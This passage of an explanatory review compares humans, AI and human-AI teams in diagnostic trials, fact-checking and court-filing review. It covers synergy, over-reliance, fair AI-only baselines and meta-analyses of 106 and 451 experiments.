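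GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Comparing it with the physicians was a secondary analysis, and the researchers did not adjust their secondary results for the number of comparisons they made. They estimated that GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, with an interval from 2 to 30. They gave no such estimate for GPT-4 against the physicians with access, which is the comparison that matters for synergy. The median for those physicians was also 16 points below GPT-4's, so GPT-4 probably did better than they did too, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

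### Whether 92% is a fair baseline

The researchers wrote GPT-4's prompt themselves, refining it over several rounds by following published advice on prompt design. They used the same wording for every case and did not edit the answers. The physicians had no training in writing prompts, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used an LLM at most once before. The 92% score therefore measures what GPT-4 could do for people who had taken time to work out how to prompt it. If the researchers refined the prompt on the same six cases, the score also somewhat overestimates how well GPT-4 would do on new cases.

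The researchers ran the prompt through GPT-4 three times per case, in separate sessions, and mixed the results with the physicians' answers for blind grading. Repeated runs show how much GPT-4's answers vary on the same case, but they do not make up for having only six cases.

Other clinicians had already questioned and examined each patient, decided what was worth recording, and written an orderly summary. Goh and colleagues edited these summaries further, for example by replacing the term livedo reticularis, which points strongly to certain diseases, with a plain description of a lacy rash. GPT-4 and the physicians in the trial read the same text, so neither had more information. The researchers warn against taking the result as support for letting an LLM diagnose patients without a physician.

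The scoring may have favored GPT-4 over the physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the rubric in a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, and report that it has 19 points per case. Four points are for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the other 15 are for naming plausible diagnoses and listing evidence for and against them. An LLM can write such lists in seconds, but a physician who spends nine minutes on a case may not write down every finding they know counts against a diagnosis. The 92% is a total score, so it does not show how often GPT-4 named the right disease.

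The baseline shows that GPT-4 could produce excellent answers to these six cases when it had a good prompt, but not how good its answers were in the physicians' own chats.

### Explanations that the trial did not test

Goh and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did better alone because its answers depend heavily on how people phrase their questions. They proposed training physicians to write prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. They also thought a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that do not fit a diagnosis.

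The trial tested none of these ideas, because everyone in the GPT-4 group had the same chatbot and no training. The closest evidence comes from comparing physicians by how often they used LLMs. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it among people who used LLMs more than once a month, and half a point lower among less frequent users. The intervals for these differences, −7 to 16 points and −8 to 7 points, are too wide to show that experience matters.

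The physicians may also have received good answers and ignored them, as the radiologists in Chen's prostate study often did. To find out, the researchers would have needed each physician's answer before the chat and a score for what GPT-4 told them. They saved the chat transcripts, but in the paper they used them only to confirm that physicians had tried the tool. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

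Later studies give some support to both training and better design. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, found that a ten-minute tutorial improved radiology residents' performance on brain MRI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice made a large difference to physicians, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses was clearly better than no advice.

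The task also matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for patients rather than what was wrong with them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores in that trial by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, and added about two minutes per case. However, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

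### A chatbot as first or second opinion

Everett and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how physicians and the AI work together. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with detailed built-in instructions and reused the six cases from the earlier trial. In one group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, they answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and could revise their answers afterwards. The AI also compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the disagreements.

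Physicians averaged 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second, against 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

The 75% figure comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second. When these physicians looked at each case again with the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Part of their gain may have come from the second look itself, which can improve an answer even without AI.

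The AI's score is 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results. The 90% appears to be a rounded median, while the physicians' scores beside it are means, so 87% is the better comparison. That puts the assisted physicians only 2 to 5 points behind the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 AI answers, five for each case, so a moderate gap could still exist.

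Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for the better result, because the AI alone had scored about the same in both trials. But they did not randomly assign physicians to ordinary ChatGPT or their version. The trials were a year apart and used different graders, and far fewer physicians in the second were new to generative AI. Any of these differences could have contributed to the better result.

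### When the AI's answer depends on the user

When the AI gave the second opinion in this trial, its analysis was not independent of the physician's, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. They later compared 29 AI analyses from each group with physicians' initial answers to the same cases. The AI's analysis included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answer, but only 3% of the time when it had gone first.

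*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how such influence affects accuracy. Eight models in 21 configurations were given 61 published cases. Each model first answered alone, then with notes from a simulated expert who had listed the right diagnosis, and also with notes from a simulated clinician who had missed it. On average, the expert's notes raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, partly because the model could copy it from the notes. The misleading notes lowered that share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. An AI's accuracy in a conversation with a clinician can therefore be much higher or lower than its accuracy alone.

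An AI that helps diagnose medical images may have no information about the scan except what a person has written. In May 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* described one such study, by Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, with 12 readers and 40 brain MRI scans. Each reader described what they saw and named three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested three of its own, and the reader could revise theirs. According to the preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, the model worked from the reader's description and a written summary of the patient's case. The researchers also gave the same text to Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

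The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the three. The last column gives the range across the three models.

| Who described the scans | Readers alone | Readers with GPT-4.1 | Models using these readers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8–83.8% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2–67.1% |

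The models diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly when neuroradiologists described the scans and about 65% when the least experienced readers described scans of the same patients. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions the most correct and complete. The neurology and neurosurgery residents could still describe a scan well enough for a model to diagnose many cases that the residents could not diagnose themselves.

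The neuroradiologists scored higher with GPT-4.1 than any of the three models did from the neuroradiologists' descriptions, which may indicate synergy. But the neuroradiologists' improvement over working alone was not statistically significant, and the models' scores already depended on the neuroradiologists' expertise.

For a system that needs human input, "AI alone" should mean the accuracy of its answers to a specified input, before anyone revises them. A study can score the AI on a standard input, such as an expert's description with a fixed prompt, and also on whatever each participant typed. Let *S* be the AI's score on the standard input, *U* its score on the participants' input and *T* the participants' final score with AI. The gap between the AI at its best and the team then has two parts:

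S − T = (S − U) + (U − T)

The difference *S* − *U* measures how much worse the AI performs because participants describe the case less well or ask worse questions. *U* − *T* measures how much performance drops after the AI has answered, when participants decide what to do with its suggestions.

If the neuroradiologists' descriptions are taken as the standard, *S* − *U* for the neurology and neurosurgery residents is between 12 and 21 points, depending on the model, while *U* − *T* is less than 5 points. The residents would therefore have gained more from writing better descriptions than from being more willing to follow the AI. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, *S* was 92% and *T* was 76%, but nobody measured *U*, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the physicians' prompts.

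### An AI that listens to the consultation

A person can also influence the AI's answer without writing anything for it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. An AI assistant listened to 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

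Doctors named up to three diagnoses after each consultation. After statistical adjustment, their lists included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors could not look anything up in either condition. The gain is therefore not comparable with the 2-point gain in the GPT-4 trial, where physicians without the AI could still use Google and UpToDate. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

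The benefit seemed to be concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where doctors did 44 points better with the assistant. In the easiest quarter, they did 8 points worse with it. But the researchers defined difficulty by how often unaided doctors got a case wrong, so a case on which a few unaided doctors happened to do badly would count as hard and then show a large gain from the AI.

The assistant also ran unseen during the unaided consultations, so Cusacovich and colleagues could score it alone in all 260. They found no significant difference between the assistant and the doctors, whether or not the doctors had its help. For assisted doctors, the odds of a correct answer were 1.24 times those of the assistant alone, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have done much better or much worse than the assistant.

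This AI-only score also depends on the doctors, because the assistant heard only the conversation. If a doctor did not ask about a recent long flight, for example, the assistant could not use that fact when considering a blood clot. In the assisted consultations, it could prompt the doctor to ask, and so get better information for its own diagnosis. Neither type of consultation shows how well the assistant would do if it questioned the patient itself.

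When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who had not seen it. Much of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The difference may reflect over-reliance, but trials that plant errors in a chatbot's advice can test for that more directly.

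### Whether the gap persists with newer models

A later trial with GPT-5 found a large gap between doctors using AI and AI alone, so the small gap in Everett's trial may not mean that doctors had learned to make better use of AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, for a set of ten difficult cases. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

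Poor prompts cannot explain this gap, because participants saw fixed suggestions instead of chatting with GPT-5. *S* and *U* are therefore the same, and the team lost all 20 points after the AI had answered. Participants had recorded their own diagnoses first, so the researchers could see when the suggestions changed their answers. In the 178 responses where the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, the participant switched to a correct answer 85 times. That is a relative AI reliance of 48%, higher than the 27% among Chen's radiologists but still less than half.

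Only one of 69 initially correct responses became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so participants may have followed wrong suggestions more often than one time in 69.

The participants with AI were right 25.4% of the time before seeing its suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the other group. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. The improvement from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate. The comparison with GPT-5 alone is less reliable because Bentegeac and colleagues did not adjust their analysis for the same people answering several cases.

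These trials used different cases and scoring, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but it was still present with GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested. A stronger model improves the AI-only score immediately, but it helps the team only if people accept its better answers.

The case for giving doctors an LLM is stronger than it was in 2024. As recently as October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* described the GPT-4 trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but Everett's and Bentegeac's trials both tested such reasoning and found that LLMs clearly improved doctors' performance. Synergy remains unproven, and the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone.

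### Rules for a fair AI-only baseline

People and the AI should start with the same information. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, the AI models received brain tumour images and structured radiology reports, while the radiologists received only the images and basic details such as the patient's age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the right diagnosis in its top three in 85.0% of cases, compared with 80.7% for board-certified radiologists. The radiologists might have done as well or better with the reports. If the AI needs a person to describe an image, researchers should state who wrote the description and also test the AI with the participants' own descriptions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which GPT-5's more accurate setup relied on descriptions by radiologists.

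Graders should also score all answers the same way, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The AI should give the same number of answers as the people. In Everett's trial, the AI proposed seven next steps without ranking them, while the physicians gave up to three. The researchers scored the AI's first three, although it might have chosen others if asked for its best three. When a rubric rewards long lists of evidence, a separate score for the final diagnosis would show whether the AI is better at diagnosing or only at writing out its reasons.

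Researchers should test the prompt on other cases and finalize it before running the AI on the study's cases. Otherwise they may end up with the wording that happens to work best on the test. They should also publish the prompt, so readers can tell whether the result shows what the AI can do with an expert's carefully refined prompt or what a typical doctor would get from it.

Researchers should run the AI several times on each case, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* queried each model four times, with no memory of earlier conversations and the randomness setting at zero. The baseline should be the average of all runs, reported with how much they varied, because a doctor using the AI once would not know which run was best.

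## Checking facts and court filings: reviewers, AI and both together

Two studies outside medicine tested people reviewing text with AI, one with online workers checking facts and the other with law students checking court filings. Both report that people and AI together did better than the AI alone. The gain in the fact-checking study came from dividing the work between people and the AI, while the gain in the court-filing study was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

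### Why people check the facts in an AI's answers

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, the training will reward plausible falsehoods. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind, describes a point at which models become too capable for people to supervise unaided. Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways to use AI to help human supervisors keep up. Bridgers's team started with fact-checking because people already find it hard and its right answers depend less on taste than ratings of quality do.

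Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the right answer. Participants recruited online then researched the sentences on the web and judged whether they were accurate.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with this verdict, which is always at least half.

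Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. A majority vote of participants was right on 80.6% of sentences in the main results and 84.7% in an appendix, both lower than the AI's accuracy.

### Dividing the sentences by confidence

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people did better. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and a majority vote of participants on 71.3%. The researchers therefore divided the work:

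1. The AI judges every sentence, and the researchers calculate its confidence.
2. On the 1,638 sentences where its confidence is above 0.62, the AI's verdict is final.
3. On the other 280, the participants' majority verdict is final. They do not see the AI's verdict.

The AI was right on about 1,513 of the sentences it kept, and people were right on about 200 of the 280 they judged, for a total of 1,713 out of 1,918 (89.3%). The AI would have got only about 169 of those 280 right. Having people judge them added some 30 correct answers, a statistically significant gain that didn't require anyone to change their mind.

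In general, if a share *p* of the cases goes to people, the combined accuracy is:

(1 − p) × (AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + p × (people's accuracy on the cases they get)

Having the AI pass some cases to people beats the AI alone whenever people do better than the AI on the cases they get, and it beats people alone whenever the AI does better than people on the cases it keeps. Passing on a small share of the work can therefore improve results even when the AI is much better on average.

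People who see the AI's answer have to decide in each case whether to believe it, and the radiologists in Chen's prostate study did this poorly. Dividing the cases between the AI and people by the AI's confidence avoids that decision, as in the rule-out and rule-in policies for mammograms.

The rule finds only the errors that the AI is unsure about. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences above the threshold, where no person would have caught them. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to supervise an AI.

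The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they scored it on, which probably inflates the result slightly. The same threshold gave 90.3% with new ratings from more practised participants, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts were unchanged.

### When low confidence does not help

Jain led a follow-up with other researchers on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions from nine datasets, including science exams, long documents and tests of spotting deception. The researchers left one dataset out of the division because the AI answered 98% of its questions correctly.

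On the remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of participants was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between the two by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a small gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI's confidence did not identify those questions. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On 122 questions where the AI was especially unsure, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. Low confidence there mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone, while in the fact-checking study it marked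 sentences that people could often settle with a web search.

Experts might have done better than these participants on the science questions. But the fact-checking result depended on confidence tracking accuracy and on people being better than the AI when it was unsure. Xu's tasks mostly did not meet these conditions.

### Nine ways of showing the AI's work

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it had passed on to them. They assigned separate groups of about 72 participants to work unaided or with one of nine forms of assistance. Eight forms showed different parts of the AI's output. The ninth, called debate, showed two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

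To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared assisted and unaided participants on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, about 111 of the 280. If assisted participants did worse on these, the assistance had misled them. The researchers report this effect as a change in the odds of a correct answer. Figures marked "about" in the table are rough conversions of those odds into accuracy.

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
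|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict only | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | about 53% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% |
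| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |

The three forms that clearly raised over-reliance all combined the verdict with something that supported it. When the AI was wrong, showing the quotations, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct answer by 54%. Showing all of these with the confidence score cut the odds by 47%, and showing only the verdict and the confidence score cut them by 30%. The first two forms were also the most helpful when the AI was right, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

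Search results with selected quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. This form shows what the AI found without its conclusions. Participants who got the search results alone did no better than unaided ones, so the improvement seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. Debate neither misled nor helped people. It gave them twice as much text as any other form, and they may have ignored it.

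A form with "no clear change" may still have been harmful. Among the forms that showed the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict, the largest estimated drop just missed statistical significance. The drop for the verdict with confidence was almost the same size and just reached it. The study is therefore weak evidence that a verdict alone is safer than a verdict with a confidence score.

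Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided participants offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, with 67.1% accuracy, but those who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did much worse.

The researchers then collected more ratings with the search results and quotations to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the divided system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, and some of the two-point gain may have come from practice. In the last round, when unaided participants had also become more skilled, the divided system scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing the AI's full output now lowered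 individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Xu and colleagues tried similar help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. They interpret this pattern as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the fact-checking study's test for over-reliance, because people did no worse than they had done unaided.

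### Checking debt cases for a court

When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's staff must check for themselves that the company has met the legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case.

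In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy other firms' unpaid debts. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether and that in 10% the court should have awarded less.

They built an assistant based on GPT-4.1 to help with these checks. For each requirement, the model extracts relevant passages from the filing, and software confirms that they appear there. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the passages.

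Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training course and then reviewed cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each group provided 204 reviews covering seven requirements, or 1,428 judgements per group. The last column of the table shows how many times the AI was wrong, calculated from the published percentages.

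| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% | 27 |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 12 |
| Debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 23 |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 17 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 8 |
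| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 5 |
| Request does not exceed the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 14 |

Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it, and they spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant.

The evidence for synergy is much weaker. Assisted students beat the AI on six of the seven requirements, but across all seven they made only about 15 more correct judgements out of 1,428, a difference the researchers did not find significant. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), included a few more cases, and in that version assisted students only tied with the AI on two of those six requirements.

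Some of the AI's errors may not be errors. The answer counted as right for each requirement was the majority view of three law students who had followed detailed guidelines. The students agreed with each other about the last payment date 88% of the time, roughly as often as the AI agreed with their majority view.

### Counting over-reliance without a first answer

Neither study asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so the two reliance rates from Schemmer's method are not available. Both instead compare assisted people with different people who worked unaided. Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance for each requirement in three steps:

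1. Take the cases on which the AI's recommendation was wrong.
2. Find those where the assisted student accepted the wrong recommendation.
3. Count only those where an unaided student had judged the requirement correctly.

The third step is meant to remove cases that were too hard for the students anyway, but it can't do so reliably because the two students are different people. Suppose the AI has no influence at all, and each student independently gets 70% of these cases right. The assisted student would still be wrong and the unaided student right in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the pairs, and all of these would count as over-reliance. Only the assisted student would be right in just as many pairs. A fairer measure is the difference between the two groups' total numbers of correct answers on the AI's errors. The researchers also compared these totals and describe a small but general tendency to over-rely.

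They report that assisted students caught the majority of the AI's mistakes. If that holds across all seven requirements, the students caught at least 54 of about 106. But they made only about 15 more correct judgements than the AI, so they must also have replaced at least 39 correct recommendations with wrong answers. They often overruled the AI, and lost much of what they gained from catching its errors by rejecting good advice.

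### How far about a hundred natural errors can go

Both studies rely on mistakes the AI happened to make, and each had only about a hundred. In the court study, these are spread over seven requirements. Only five errors are on the sworn declaration, so one student's decision changes the share caught by 20 percentage points. Some errors also count more than once, because several students reviewed the same case.

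The type of mistake also matters, because if the AI overlooks a defect, someone may have to pay a debt that the company has not proven, whereas a false alarm mainly takes up the court's time. None of the cases had a defect in the sworn declaration or in the proof of agreement, so all 13 AI errors on those two requirements were false alarms. These errors therefore can't be used to judge whether students would notice a defect that the AI had missed.

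The fact-checking study got more errors per comparison by focusing on sentences where the AI was unsure, and several participants rated each sentence. But the statistical model allowed for differences between participants and not between sentences, so it probably overstates the certainty that the results apply to other mistakes. All the errors were also in cases where the AI's answers had differed between runs. A mistake that the AI makes every time, shown with a high confidence score, might mislead people more.

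The sentences that the AI got wrong were also harder for people, and the comparison with unaided participants accounts for that difference. But researchers would have to plant AI errors to compare a right and a wrong verdict on the same sentence.

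## Do teams beat their better member? Results pooled across 106 experiments

Each study described so far tested one or a few AIs on a narrow range of tasks. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and find when it is larger or smaller. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

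### Which experiments qualified

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which together contained 106 experiments and 370 usable comparisons.

To qualify, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Synergy means the team beats its better member, and researchers can tell which member is better only by scoring each alone.

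This requirement excluded most experiments on generative AI. Few had measured performance at all, and those that did usually compared people with and without the AI but didn't score the AI alone. The requirement also excluded tasks that a person and an AI can do only together.

### A common scale for different experiments

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or the quality of a piece of work. To combine them, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

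g = J × (team average − baseline average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between participants. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If unaided people average 70%, people with AI average 75% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, g is about 0.5. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

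The same gain in accuracy can produce very different values of g. A gain of 5 points is one standard deviation among specialists whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, but a third of one among online workers whose scores have a standard deviation of 15. A pooled g therefore shows the direction and rough size of an effect, but not how many more diagnoses would be correct.

### Results by relative skill and type of task

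| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better member, human stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better member, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against the better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
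| Team against the better member, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The first two rows compare the same teams with two different baselines. Teams usually beat both members when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when it was better, as in the prostate studies. The overall figure of −0.23 against the better member is about what we would expect if the AI had been stronger in seven of every ten comparisons. With a different mix of AI systems, the average could have been zero or positive.

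In more than 95% of these human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above either alone. The explanation is plausible, but these scores can't confirm it. People and the AI may have made more similar mistakes on the reviews than on the birds, which would have left less room for synergy.

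Part of the measured loss may be a statistical artefact. The baseline is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. If people, the AI and the team were all equally good, the team would still tend to score slightly below the baseline. This effect is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good, so it can't account for much of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

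Decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, made up about 85% of the comparisons. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, in which participants produced something open-ended, such as a text. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. The researchers think creation tasks suit teams because these tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

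Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, as the fact-checking study did when it assigned sentences by the AI's confidence. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

People may have had something to add even in experiments where the team did worse than its better member. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when a statistical rule combines independent human and AI judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes one example, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI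 made different errors. The difficulty seems to arise when one person has to decide how much to believe the AI.

### What the average leaves out

The 370 results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that 97.7% of this variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular hospital or court.

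The pooled intervals also include little of the uncertainty that comes from which cases were chosen. The researchers gave more weight to experiments that measured people precisely, but some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. As in reader studies, having many participants can't make up for having few cases.

Researchers and journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias for synergy, where it would in any case make teams look better than they are. For uplift, less precise results tended to show larger gains, which is a possible sign of this bias, so the true uplift may be smaller than 0.64.

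People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Berger and colleagues reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten gave feedback. Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither was clearly different from zero.

The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. But the +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Chen's radiologists received a summary of their past accuracy before a second study and still overruled the AI too often, though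 they did not learn the right answer after each scan.

### Whether newer AI changes the result

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers experiments from before today's LLMs, often with simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The loss may also have been disappearing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

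A much larger update does not support that hope. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for papers on generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 451 experiments, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). In experiments that also scored the AI alone, the team fell short of its better member by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

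That loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, but it remained statistically significant. The two analyses share few experiments, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to older AI. Comparing them does not show that the gap has grown, because the experiments used different tasks and people.

The agents may have missed some papers or misread others. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another company checked 30 more and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in this larger collection, but the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

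### How often an arm is missing

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 of the 451 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. The other 397 experiments can show uplift but not synergy. The 54 may also be unusual, for example if researchers are more likely to score the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

Research on medical imaging often has the opposite gap. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for broken bones on CT scans. The table shows their pooled results for whole patients.

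| Who read the scans | Number of results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 29 | 89% | 92% |
| Readers alone | 7 | 83% | 93% |
| Readers with AI | 3 | 88% | 93% |

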